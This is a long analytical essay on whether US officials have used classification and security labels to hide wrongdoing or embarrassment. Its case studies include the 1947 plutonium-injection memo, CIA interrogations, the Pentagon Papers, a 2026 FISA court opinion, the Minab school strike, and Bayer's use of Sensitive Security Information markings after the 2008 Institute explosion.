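A declassified text with nothing sensitive in it is weaker evidence of a cover-up, because it shows that the secrecy was unnecessary but not why it was imposed. In 2004 the Defense Intelligence Agency blacked out parts of a biographical sketch of Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, although the government had already declassified the document. The redacted passages said that he drank scotch and pisco sours and liked parties, as Goitein and Shapiro recount. Carelessness explains this better than a cover-up does. The withholding of the accident report in *Reynolds* is more suspicious, but the motive for it is also unproven.

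The weakest evidence that an institution used classification to hide wrongdoing or embarrassment is that secrecy was convenient for it. A report on an agency's failure will embarrass the agency whether or not it also contains real secrets. Convenience is a good reason to ask more questions, but it proves very little because honest classification is often convenient too.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 memorandum

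By April 1947, doctors working for the US atomic bomb programme had injected plutonium into seventeen hospital patients. They wanted to learn how the body absorbs and excretes the metal so they could protect the workers who handled it. The existence of plutonium was a military secret during the war, so there was a legitimate reason to classify the first reports on the injections.

That claim had weakened by December 1946, when Hymer Friedell, formerly one of the programme's senior doctors, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. He thought the current declassification guide already allowed everything the report would reveal. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the programme in January 1947 and soon reversed his recommendation. A declassification officer wrote in February that the report would have "a very poor effect on the public" and could expose the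 experimenters and the government to "a devastating lawsuit". *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), prints the officer's comments. President Clinton set up the committee in 1994 to investigate such research.

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote a memorandum headed "Medical Experiments on Humans". He asked that nobody release a document that mentioned such experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He instructed officials to classify these documents as secret, and did not mention a foreign enemy or a weapon. In a transcription by the blogger Valtin (2012), Haywood also wrote that the commission's general manager had prohibited more work of this kind.

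In July 1947 Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory, told the Atomic Energy Commission that the laboratory's biology and health directors thought releasing two of the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The commission again refused to release them, because the doctors had not given the plutonium as a treatment.

In 1995, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that the Atomic Energy Commission had kept the plutonium injections secret "because of public relations and legal liability concerns". It traced part of the embarrassment to the commission's new rules. In two 1947 letters, the general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that an experiment offer some hope of helping the patient and that the patient's consent be documented in writing. None of the seventeen injections had met either condition. The commission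 would declassify past experiments only if they satisfied the new rules, so those that fell short stayed secret.

The instruction also caused ordinary overclassification. According to ACHRE, H. A. Fidler, who received Haywood's memorandum, said in May that his staff were interpreting "human experiment" very strictly and counting routine checks on plant workers. Records of ordinary medical check-ups therefore got the same marking as records of unethical experiments.

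Officials maintained for decades that the secrecy had only protected national security, according to Deseret News (1994). A longer report on the injections, completed in 1950, became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. Haywood's memorandum became public in 1994, 47 years after he wrote it. No official was prosecuted for the secrecy, but Clinton apologised for the experiments in 1995, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over twelve of the patients, only one of whom was still alive.

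The committee did not settle whether the patients had consented. The declassification officer had written that they probably had, and one of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that they had agreed orally. If so, the experiments at Chicago were less abusive than they looked. The commission would still have had the same reason to hide them, because it had no documents to defend itself with in court.

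### CIA detention and interrogation

From 2002 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them by methods that included waterboarding. The government classified the prisons' existence and locations, the methods, and for years even the prisoners' own accounts of their treatment. It argued that disclosure would expose intelligence methods, help al-Qaeda train its members to resist questioning, and betray the foreign governments that hosted the prisons.

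Some of this was true, since several host governments faced legal and political trouble at home once reporters identified them. But the secrecy also kept Americans from debating whether their government should use torture. Goitein and Shapiro point out that the debate depended on leaks and began only after the programme was well under way. The Washington Post described the prisons in November 2005, and President Bush acknowledged them in September 2006.

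The main official findings came in December 2014, when the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. The committee's staff had reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. They counted at least 119 prisoners and concluded that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 of them, including Khaled El-Masri, whose lawsuit the courts had dismissed to protect state secrets. They also found that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress, mostly about how well its harsh interrogation methods worked and how severe they were.

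The study also describes the CIA giving classified information to journalists, some of it inaccurate, to show that the interrogations were effective. These disclosures are stronger evidence of concealment than the secrecy itself, because facts too dangerous to publish would be dangerous even when they flattered the agency. The study also quotes an internal CIA email from July 2003 about the White House's worry that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he learned what was going on. Powell had the highest security clearances, so keeping him uninformed had nothing to do with keeping secrets from al-Qaeda.

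In its formal response, the CIA accepted that it had managed parts of the programme badly and made some inaccurate statements. It denied a systematic effort to mislead and maintained that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the study as partisan and objected that the staff had interviewed none of the people involved. The staff had avoided interviews because a criminal investigation was under way. Readers outside the government cannot settle these disputes because the full study, of more than 6,700 pages, is still classified.

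In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, had 92 videotapes of interrogations destroyed. A colleague wrote in an email at the time that Rodriguez thought the tapes would "make us look terrible" if they became public. The email, which the government released in 2010 after a lawsuit, comes close to a written admission that he wanted to avoid embarrassment. Rodriguez has also said that he wanted to protect the officers whose faces appeared on the tapes. Both motives are believable, but the CIA could have protected the officers by blurring their faces or locking the tapes in a safe. Only destroying the tapes ensured that no court or congressional committee would ever watch them.

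The main findings on the CIA's interrogation programme became public about twelve years after it began. A federal prosecutor investigated the destruction of interrogation tapes and the treatment of about a hundred prisoners, including two who had died. The Justice Department had closed the inquiries by 2012 without charging anyone. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about waterboarding, went to prison in 2013 for giving a reporter the name of a covert colleague.

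### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a history of American decisions about Vietnam since 1945. His staff finished it in January 1969, in 47 volumes totaling about 7,000 pages. Every volume was marked Top Secret because they had quoted thousands of documents that were already classified.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, copied most of it and gave it to the New York Times, which began publishing extracts on 13 June 1971. Readers learned that the Johnson administration had backed secret raids on the North Vietnamese coast in 1964. It had also drafted a congressional resolution authorising war more than two months before the naval clash in the Gulf of Tonkin that President Johnson gave as his reason for requesting one.

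The Nixon administration went to court to stop the newspaper from publishing more. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, arguing for the government before the Supreme Court, told the justices that further publication would cause deaths and delay both the end of the war and the return of American prisoners. He had about a day to prepare and could not read all 47 volumes, so he asked officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency which items worried them most. He cut their list to eleven for a sealed brief. The court ruled against the government by six votes to three on 30 June.

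Griswold returned to the subject in a February 1989 Washington Post article, *Secrets Not Worth Keeping*. By then, he wrote, he had yet to find "any trace of a threat" to national security in what the newspapers had printed. He added that, in his long experience with classified material, the people who classify it are mainly concerned with "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another".

Critics of secrecy quote Griswold's statement more than almost any other, and it carries weight because he was repudiating his own argument. But he was a lawyer who had relied on what other officials told him, and he had not classified the study himself. He could report that he had seen no harm in eighteen years, but his remark about embarrassment was a general opinion, and he gave no evidence about why anyone had classified these particular volumes. Ellsberg had also held back the four volumes on diplomatic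 negotiations, which worried the State Department most, so the lack of harm Griswold described followed the publication of only the less sensitive part.

The White House's own recordings contain better evidence of embarrassment. On 14 June 1971 Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, told him that ordinary people would conclude from the Pentagon Papers that they could not trust the government. However, the study ended before Nixon took office and mostly embarrassed his Democratic predecessors. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger was then negotiating in secret with China and feared that a government unable to keep its papers private would look unreliable. The administration probably went to court because it worried about both public trust and diplomacy.

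The Pentagon Papers prove that the government exaggerated the danger of publication when it argued before the Supreme Court, and that secrecy had kept important facts about the war from voters and Congress. They are weaker evidence that anyone classified the study to hide those facts. The government did not release the complete text until June 2011, forty years after most of it had appeared in newspapers and books. Nobody was punished for withholding it. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison, but a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because people working for the White House had broken into his psychiatrist's office. Several people involved in the break-in were convicted.

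### The surveillance ruling of March 2026

In two disputes from 2026, the documents are still secret and the motive for withholding them is unproven. One concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government make American technology companies help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government also collects the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners. A special court reviews the programme in secret every year.

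On 17 March 2026 that court approved the surveillance for another year and issued a classified opinion about it. According to a WIRED report summarised in VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), the court had objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee who has read the opinion, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses". He put the details in a classified letter that only senators and cleared staff could read (Wyden, 2026).

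The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, before the Senate voted on renewing Section 702. In their letter, reproduced in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* from Senator Wyden's office, they described a declassification review already under way and accepted that it must protect intelligence sources and methods. The administration missed that date. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it then missed the 180-day legal deadline, which fell on 13 September. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff gave the administration until 6 November to explain the delay. EPIC sued for the opinion on 24 November, 72 days after the legal deadline.

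Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The timing gives this some support. Congress is still deciding whether to renew the surveillance law, and a court opinion documenting many violations would help those who want to restrict it. The government loses little by waiting, because the court's approval lets the surveillance continue until March 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

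The government maintains that the opinion needs careful review before release, which is plausible because a ruling on how analysts search intercepted messages could reveal what the tools can and cannot find. During a Senate debate reported by The Intercept (2026), Cotton, who supports the programme, accused Wyden of a "long-standing practice of distorting highly classified material in public". But Cotton had himself asked for the opinion to be released within about two weeks, so he evidently thought officials could remove the real secrets in that time.

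The public record shows a missed legal deadline, which is a violation whatever the reason, but it contains no evidence of the motive. If the opinion is published, readers will see how much of it needed redaction. If only a few technical details were blacked out, eight months of review would be hard to explain. The Justice Department gave the ruling to Congress in April, so the administration has not hidden it from all of its overseers.

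### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while some Iranian officials have put it above 175. Reuters reported within a week that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible. By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

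The Pentagon's stated reason for not releasing its findings on the Iran school strike is that the inquiry is unfinished, not that the findings are secret. When Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account in July, a Pentagon official replied that "the investigation is ongoing", according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, had testified in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active missile base, and had promised transparency once it was finished. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible.

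Several reports make it harder to believe that the inquiry simply needed more time:

- The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press, whose story appears as 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).
- Members of Congress said that the officer in charge had submitted a first version of the report in April and that Cooper's command had kept it since then, according to the television station KEYT.
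- Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon colleagues that the report would not come out before the elections of 3 November. Bloomberg reported this in October, and DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, relayed it for the campaigning website Antiwar.com.

The last of these would be close to an admission of motive if the advisers had put it in writing and the document became public, but so far it is an account from unnamed officials. The election also cannot be the whole explanation, because the findings were still unpublished three weeks after it. An official review of a first draft can legitimately take months, especially when investigators must establish who approved a target. Press reports suggest that this review has to cover outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

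Members of Congress worried in the summer that the administration would classify the results of the Pentagon's investigation into the school strike in Minab, Iran. NBC News' *Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized* quotes Senator Mark Kelly as saying, "Of course they are going to try to classify the report." Classification may be justified for parts of the report, such as how the military learned about the neighbouring base. But the Pentagon publicly admitted its role in earlier mistakes, including an attack on an Afghan hospital that killed at least 42 people and a bombing in Iraq that killed more than 100 civilians. It could therefore say who fired the missile, and roughly what went wrong, without revealing its intelligence methods. If it classifies those conclusions too, it will have to explain why it is treating Minab differently from the earlier cases.

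### Are the famous cases typical?

Known scandals are poor evidence of how often classification hides wrongdoing or embarrassment, because only exposed secrets can be counted and secrets are not exposed at random. A defender of official secrecy could rightly object that there have been only a few scandals in eighty years, out of many millions of documents classified each year, and that justified secrets rarely get written about. Critics can rightly answer that successful cover-ups are missing from the list too.

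The secrets that become public can give a misleading picture of how often classification hides wrongdoing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 of an agency's 100,000 secrets, or 1%, hide wrongdoing. Suppose also that 1% of the other secrets, or 990, become public. If reporters and leakers look for scandal and expose 20% of the secrets that hide wrongdoing, those 200 make up about 17% of all exposed secrets, and the agency looks far worse than it is. If officials guard the secrets that hide wrongdoing so well that only one gets out, the share is about 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure.

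Evidence points in both directions. Goitein and Shapiro report that agencies release at least some material 92% of the time when members of the public ask them to review particular records. But these requests, like appeals, are not a random sample, and they cover only a tiny part of what is classified. On the other side, the CIA's destroyed tapes can never be declassified, and Haywood's memorandum surfaced only because a president ordered agencies to search their old files for this kind of experiment.

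The long delays also make recent concealment look rarer than it may be. If a concealed document typically takes ten to fifty years to emerge, most of what officials chose to hide after 2015 would still be secret, so a drop in known cases would not show that behaviour had improved.

The proven cases show that American officials have used classification to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, but not how often. To estimate that better, investigators would need to draw classified files at random and examine why each one was marked, including the emails and drafts around it. The official reviews since 1956 mostly checked whether a document met the rules for classification. Haywood's instruction shows why that is not enough, since a clerk who stamped a plutonium report "secret" in May 1947 was correctly following the commission's orders.

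## Does the ban on classifying information to hide wrongdoing work?

When Colonel Haywood told officials in 1947 to classify records that might lead to lawsuits, no presidential order forbade it. Presidents have banned such secrecy since 1972, but there is no public record of an agency punishing anyone for breaking the ban. The ban applies only when an official classified something for a forbidden reason, which outsiders can rarely prove. Judges have also let agencies withhold embarrassing information when there was a sound security reason to do so.

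### The forbidden purposes

Section 1.7 of Obama's 2009 order forbids officials to classify information for any of four purposes. The first is to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", which covers anything from a crime to a wrongly completed form. The second is to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency", even if nobody broke a rule. The third is to "restrain competition", for example by marking a technical report secret so that only a favoured contractor can use it in a bid. The fourth is a catch-all, to "prevent or delay the release of information that does not require protection". This bars an official from marking a harmless report secret until after an election.

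The same section bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. That rule depends only on what the information is, so nobody has to prove why an official classified it.

The order remains in force. Both the Trump and Biden administrations retained it, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act. In August, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) still treated it as the source of the classification rules.

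President Nixon issued the first version of the ban in March 1972, nine months after newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers. His order forbade classifying information "in order to conceal inefficiency or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. It did not mention breaking the law. President Carter added "violations of law" in 1978, after Watergate and after congressional investigators exposed illegal spying on Americans.

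Carter's order said that classification "may not be used to conceal" such things. In 1982 President Reagan kept the reference to violations of law but restored Nixon's phrase "in order to" and his catch-all, which Carter had dropped. President Clinton set out the four purposes as a numbered list in 1995. Bush (2003), in *Executive Order 13292*, kept that list but removed a separate rule against classifying information when there was significant doubt. Obama restored that rule and extended the ban to keeping information classified or failing to declassify it. Before then, an official who kept an old file secret only to spare the agency embarrassment could argue that the ban covered just the original decision to classify it.

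Nuclear weapons information comes under the Atomic Energy Act, and the Department of Energy adopted a parallel ban for it in 1997, after the revelations about the plutonium injections. The rule also forbids officials from classifying information to withhold it if it bears solely on the environment or on the health and safety of the public and workers. The word "solely" limits this provision a great deal, since it would not cover a report that listed workers' radiation doses alongside details of a weapon's composition.

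### What "in order to" means in practice

The damage standard already bars officials from classifying a report if its release would not damage national security. The ban on forbidden purposes therefore makes a difference only when release would do such damage and an official classified the report for one of those purposes.

The order's wording suggests that the ban should cover a report even if it contains information that needs protection. The items on lawbreaking, embarrassment and competition are not limited to information that needs no protection, as the catch-all is. But if a judge had to release everything that an official had classified for a bad reason, an informant might die because of somebody else's misconduct. It would make more sense to protect the informant's name and punish the official. The order allows this in principle, since its penalties do not depend on releasing the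 document.

Judges in Freedom of Information Act cases rule only on the document, and they have mostly asked whether the agency had a sound security reason. In 2018 a conservative legal group sought a State Department report about the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees. Boasberg (2018), in *American Center for Law and Justice v. United States Department of State*, held that the department could withhold even embarrassing passages if they were properly classified "independent of any desire to avoid embarrassment", quoting a 1991 decision.

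In a suit over documents about fourteen "high value" prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the government had violated the ban by classifying the material to conceal violations of law. The court declined to address the argument because the ACLU had disputed only one of the five harms that the CIA predicted, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. According to FindLaw's *ACLU v. U.S. Dept. of Defense* (2011), the appeals judges also accepted the trial judge's decision not to read the documents in private, so no judge examined them.

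Requesters also struggle to prove why an agency classified a file when they can't see it. In *Billington v. Department of Justice* (1998), the judge dismissed as "unsubstantiated accusations" a claim that the FBI had run an illegal "dirty tricks" campaign. Evidence of bad faith can help, because it makes a judge more likely to read the disputed pages. But requesters have a better chance if they challenge the agency's claim that disclosure would cause harm. In 2019 Boasberg rejected some of the FBI's redactions in a suit by CNN because the FBI had not explained how disclosure would damage relations with any foreign country.

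Sometimes the harm officials predict is embarrassment itself. A federal judge wrote in 2005 that diplomacy can make it important "not to embarrass a foreign country or its leaders". In 2012 a classification guide from US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, let officials classify information that would "embarrass any Coalition members". In *Overclassification*, Aftergood (2014) considered this inconsistent with the ban. Central Command could reply that embarrassing an ally harms foreign relations, and the order counts such harm as damage. But the guide let officials classify information because it was embarrassing, without judging whether its release would harm relations.

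### From a complaint to a penalty

An employee with lawful access to a document can challenge its classification. Agencies must protect the employee from retaliation and have an impartial official or panel review the challenge. The employee can then appeal to the interagency panel, whose rulings only the president can overturn. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals of all kinds waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. A successful challenge changes only the marking, since the reviewers do not need to establish why someone classified the document.

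People inside or outside the government can also complain to the Information Security Oversight Office. The office's director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order, though the agency can appeal to the president. The director can report a violation to the agency but cannot discipline anyone.

That decision belongs to the agency, which may have benefited from the secrecy. Under section 5.5, employees face penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal if they "knowingly, willfully, or negligently" classify information in violation of the order. If someone shows "reckless disregard or a pattern of error", the agency must at least take away that person's authority to classify. The order sets the same penalties for leaking secrets as for classifying improperly, but leakers can also go to prison under separate criminal laws.

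If the agency does nothing, an outsider cannot sue to make it act. Section 6.2 says the order creates no right "enforceable at law" against the government or its employees. A requester can sue for a document under the Freedom of Information Act, but cannot sue to have the person who classified it punished.

### Three complaints

On 6 May 2004 Aftergood asked the Information Security Oversight Office to investigate the classification of an Army report on Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Its author, Major General Antonio Taguba, had found "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses" of prisoners. The paragraph containing those words was marked Secret, as were later passages describing the offences. The public knew about the offences only because someone had leaked the report. General Peter Pace, the second-highest officer in the US military, told reporters he did not know why the report was secret,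 and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said, "you'd have to ask the classifier."

Leonard (2004), then the office's director, replied almost six months later. The Pentagon had declassified most of the secret passages, including the one Aftergood had quoted. Rumsfeld had reminded commanders to hold classifiers accountable, and new training was on the way. Leonard wrote that he was "impressed". In the letter, he did not say who had classified the report or why, whether that person had broken the ban, or whether anyone would face a penalty.

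The classifier may have acted from habit. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Leonard had asked the Pentagon that July about secret passages in a different document, a memo on interrogating detainees, and had blamed a "bureaucratic impulse" to classify "almost reflexively". The Army had also ordered Taguba's investigation itself, so it was not hiding the abuse from everyone, but it could still have wanted to hide it from the public. Leonard's letter did not rule that out.

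Leonard later filed a complaint of his own. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency (NSA) official who had been in contact with a reporter, with illegally keeping secret documents. The first count concerned an email called "What a Success", which congratulated staff on a demonstration they had given the agency's director. Prosecutors said the email revealed technical details and a specific level of effort by the NSA. Leonard (2011), who had retired and was helping Drake's lawyers without pay, replied that it contained no technical details, only unclassified nicknames for projects. The NSA declassified the email during the prosecution, but the government continued to defend the original classification.

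Prosecutors dropped the felony charges against Drake in June 2011, when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Leonard then asked the oversight office to find out whether officials had wilfully broken the classification rules and should be punished. He complained about a document that did not meet the damage standard, but he did not accuse anyone of classifying it to hide a crime, so the case tested the penalties more than the ban on concealment.

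John Fitzpatrick, by then the office's director, took 17 months to reply. He found "no violation", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed* (2013), and said the office had no authority over decisions to prosecute. Leonard (2012) answered that he objected to officials continuing to defend the first marking with false statements about the email's contents, and that he had never thought the marking itself was wilful. The order also forbids people to "continue the classification" of information improperly, so his objection fell within the office's remit.

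Fitzpatrick had to rule on motive more directly in a case about US Marines who had filmed themselves urinating on corpses in Afghanistan. In February 2012 a general classified other images and records from the investigation, but not the video that had appeared on the internet. Military Times' *Attorneys important evidence kept from defense in Marine Corps urination case* (2013) reports that Major James Weirick, a Marine Corps lawyer, alleged in a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general that the commandant's legal advisers had sought the classification partly to "conceal violations of law, and prevent embarrassment". Weirick later made similar allegations to the oversight office.

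Fitzpatrick (2014) interviewed the general and the other officials involved and concluded that the "primary motivation" was to keep troops safe and protect their tactics and equipment. The secrecy had not stopped investigations or disciplinary action, and the general had referred his decision for further review within four weeks. These facts make it unlikely that he wanted to hide the crimes from investigators, but he could still have wanted to keep the pictures from the public. Some Marine Corps officials had advised him not to classify the material, and his original memorandum gave no reason other than national security.

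Leonard objected that some of the classified photographs showed only Marines posing with corpses. He was not neutral, since he had advised the defence in a related court-martial, but his objection needed an answer that addressed those photographs separately. The test Fitzpatrick used is also weaker than the order's text, which does not contain the word "primary". A general who mainly wanted to protect troops but also hoped to avoid a scandal would pass Fitzpatrick's test.

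Leonard (2016) told Congress in *Examining the Costs of Overclassification on Transparency and Security* that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever faced sanctions for improper classification. Agencies can discipline employees without announcing it, so there may have been cases he did not know about. But agencies are supposed to notify the oversight office when someone violates the classification rules, and Leonard ran that office for five years.

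### What the ban still achieves

A rule can affect people's behaviour even if nobody enforces it. Officials who make original classification decisions must take annual training that covers the penalties for classifying improperly. In the Drake case, the NSA's expert witness planned to tell the jury that officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, so the agency's senior classifiers evidently know about the ban. The witness also planned to testify that "What a Success" deserved its Secret marking.

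The ban also gives people who object to a marking a specific rule to cite, as Aftergood and Weirick did. It has served as a model for other rules. The Justice Department's 2009 policy on the state secrets privilege contains a similar list of forbidden purposes, and that October Congress passed a law that put nearly the same limits on Sensitive Security Information.

The ban may also have prevented instructions like Haywood's. An official who wants to classify a document to avoid a lawsuit now has to give a security reason, which a colleague or judge can examine. But an official who knows the rule is less likely to write down a forbidden motive, which makes concealment harder to prove. Nobody has measured either effect.

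### Would different wording work better?

Reformers could forbid classifying any evidence of a crime, whatever the motive, much as the order already does for basic research. International principles on secrecy take a similar approach to gross violations of human rights. The table compares the present rules with two possible replacements, assuming each is enforced.

| Rule | Taguba's paragraph about criminal abuse | A file that records an official's crime and names an informant | Harsh interrogation that government lawyers had approved |
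|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Public, if its release would do no damage | Secret, at least in part | Secret, if its release would do damage |
| No secrecy for evidence of crimes | Public | Public, including the informant's name | Depends on who decides whether it was a crime |
| No secrecy for evidence of crimes, except details that would do serious damage | Public | Public without the name | Depends on who decides whether it was a crime |

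Banning secrecy for all evidence of crimes would go too far. Intelligence files are full of evidence of crimes by terrorists and foreign agents, and spying abroad usually breaks local law. The rule would have to cover only violations of American law by people working for the US government, and to let prosecutors delay publication while they investigated.

An exception for dangerous details would protect the informant, but agencies would probably apply it too broadly. "Serious damage" is already the standard for a Secret marking, and agencies have a lot of practice describing it. The exception would work better if a reviewer outside the agency had to approve each redaction.

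Neither new rule would settle whether conduct was criminal. The Justice Department had approved the CIA's interrogation methods in secret opinions, so under either rule the CIA could have replied that its files contained no evidence of a crime. The order also makes the Attorney General, who heads the same department, responsible for interpreting it. One solution would be to apply the rule once an official investigator had found a probable crime, as Taguba had. Agencies might then discourage investigators from using the word "criminal", but they would have to persuade someone whose job was to find out what had happened.

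Leonard's proposals were mostly about who checks the claim. He wanted independent experts to review disputed classifications for Congress and the courts, and agencies' inspectors general to audit more of them. He also suggested that prosecutors consult a body such as the interagency appeals panel before basing a criminal case on a document's classification. Reviewers using his method would require the agency to describe the damage disclosure would do, then compare that description with the document. They would not have to establish anyone's motive. For example, they could have tested the claim about technical details in the email "What a Success" by reading it.

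## How have labels for unclassified security information been used against oversight?

Classifying information requires an authorised official, a harm that the official can describe, and an end date, although these rules are hard to enforce. Labels for unclassified security information have fewer requirements, and private companies can apply some of them. In 2009 a chemical company admitted that it had sought to use one such label partly to prevent public debate about a poisonous chemical stored at its plant.

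### How the labels work

The label Sensitive Security Information (SSI) dates from the aircraft hijackings of the early 1970s. A 1974 law let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold information that would endanger air travellers, even when requested under the Freedom of Information Act. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave control of the label to the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014) traces how the label grew to cover 16 categories of information. It applies mainly to information whose release would be "detrimental to the security of transportation", but the law also mentions privacy and trade secrets.

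Airline staff, port workers and local police have to follow security plans, but few of them have clearances. They can read sensitive security information (SSI) if their work requires it. Someone who releases it without permission may face a civil fine or dismissal, but not a criminal charge.

The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 brought ports and many waterside factories into a similar system under the Coast Guard. The companies that run these sites write security plans and mark their own sensitive documents, so their lawyers can put a government secrecy label on records of the companies' own conduct.

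Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which President Obama created by executive order in 2010, is a much broader label that includes SSI. It covers any unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Some of this information, such as records on campaign funds, has little to do with security.

| | Classified information | SSI | CUI |
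|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Release could damage national security | Release would harm transport security | A law, regulation or policy requires or permits protection |
| Who applies the label | Authorised officials, and cleared staff who repeat their secrets | Agency staff and regulated companies | Most staff and contractors who handle the information |
| End date | Normally within 10 or 25 years, later for some sensitive records | None, but the rules favour release on request after three years | No fixed date |
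| Does it defeat a public-records request? | Yes, if properly classified | Yes | Not by itself |
| Review outside the agency | An interagency panel or a court | A court | A court |

Congress added the three-year rule for SSI in 2006 after complaints about the TSA. The Secretary of Homeland Security can override the rule in writing. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found that the TSA had no guidance on what counted as SSI or who could apply the label, and no system for tracking marked documents or removing labels that were no longer needed.

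### The explosion at Institute

At about 10:30 p.m. on 28 August 2008, a waste-treatment tank burst in an insecticide unit at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia. The explosion killed two workers, Barry Withrow and Bill Oxley, and people felt it ten miles away. The blast was about 80 feet from a tank that could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Debris damaged the tank's protective blanket, but Bayer said it knew of no evidence that any MIC had escaped.

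Local emergency services had trouble finding out what was burning. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012), the transcript of an April 2009 hearing, quotes a plant guard's reply to an emergency dispatcher: "I'm only allowed to tell you that we have an emergency in the plant." Officials waited nearly three hours to hear which chemicals were involved. Bayer later said nobody had told the guard to withhold anything and that he had followed the region's emergency plan. The company had not yet invoked any security law, so this silence may have been just bad planning.

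The security claim came in January 2009, while the US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and publishes its findings, was interviewing workers at the plant. On 15 January, its investigators asked how much MIC the company kept, how it protected the chemical, and whether it could use a different process.

In his written testimony, *Statement of William B. Buckner*, the chief executive of Bayer CropScience said the questions led the company to study the Maritime Transportation Security Act. Some managers thought they could use the act to refuse to answer, and hoped the board might then limit its inquiry to the unit that had exploded. About a week later, the company concluded that it could not withhold the information from the board but might be able to stop the board from discussing it in public.

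Bayer's lawyers argued that the plant's barge dock on the Kanawha River brought the entire site under maritime security law, including production units that had nothing to do with shipping. The company then stamped about 2,000 pages of documents as SSI. Bart Stupak, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said company counsel had instructed that the marking be "liberal" and cover any reference to equipment, piping or documents involving MIC or chlorine.

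Bayer was the first company to try to use SSI to limit what the board could do with company documents. The board had planned a public meeting near the plant for March 2009 but postponed it because it did not know what it could lawfully say. Buckner denied that Bayer had asked for the postponement, and a board official confirmed that it had not. But Greg Walden, the senior Republican at the hearing, said that the board and the Coast Guard had at first taken Bayer's assertions at face value, partly because neither knew how the rules applied to a chemical plant.

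### What Bayer admitted

Buckner told the House subcommittee that Bayer had sought SSI protection partly out of "a desire to limit negative publicity generally about the company". Bayer had also wanted "to avoid public pressure to reduce the volume of MIC" at the plant, or calls to stop producing it. He conceded that the effort was "motivated, in part, by a desire to prevent that public debate".

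Buckner also cited Bayer's "legitimate security concerns" and its view that the board was straying beyond the accident. He said the company believed security rules would have kept it from fully defending its safety measures in any public argument about MIC. He stressed that Bayer had given the board the sensitive information, and that the Coast Guard and the TSA, not Bayer, had the final say over what was SSI.

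These reasons deserve some weight, because a large tank of poison near a town is a plausible target for terrorists, and a drawing of its pipes and valves could help them. But the presence of MIC at Institute was already public knowledge. Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, had led a hearing in West Virginia about the same plant in December 1984, days after the Bhopal disaster. The instruction to strike every mention of equipment involving two chemicals also went far beyond protecting a few dangerous details.

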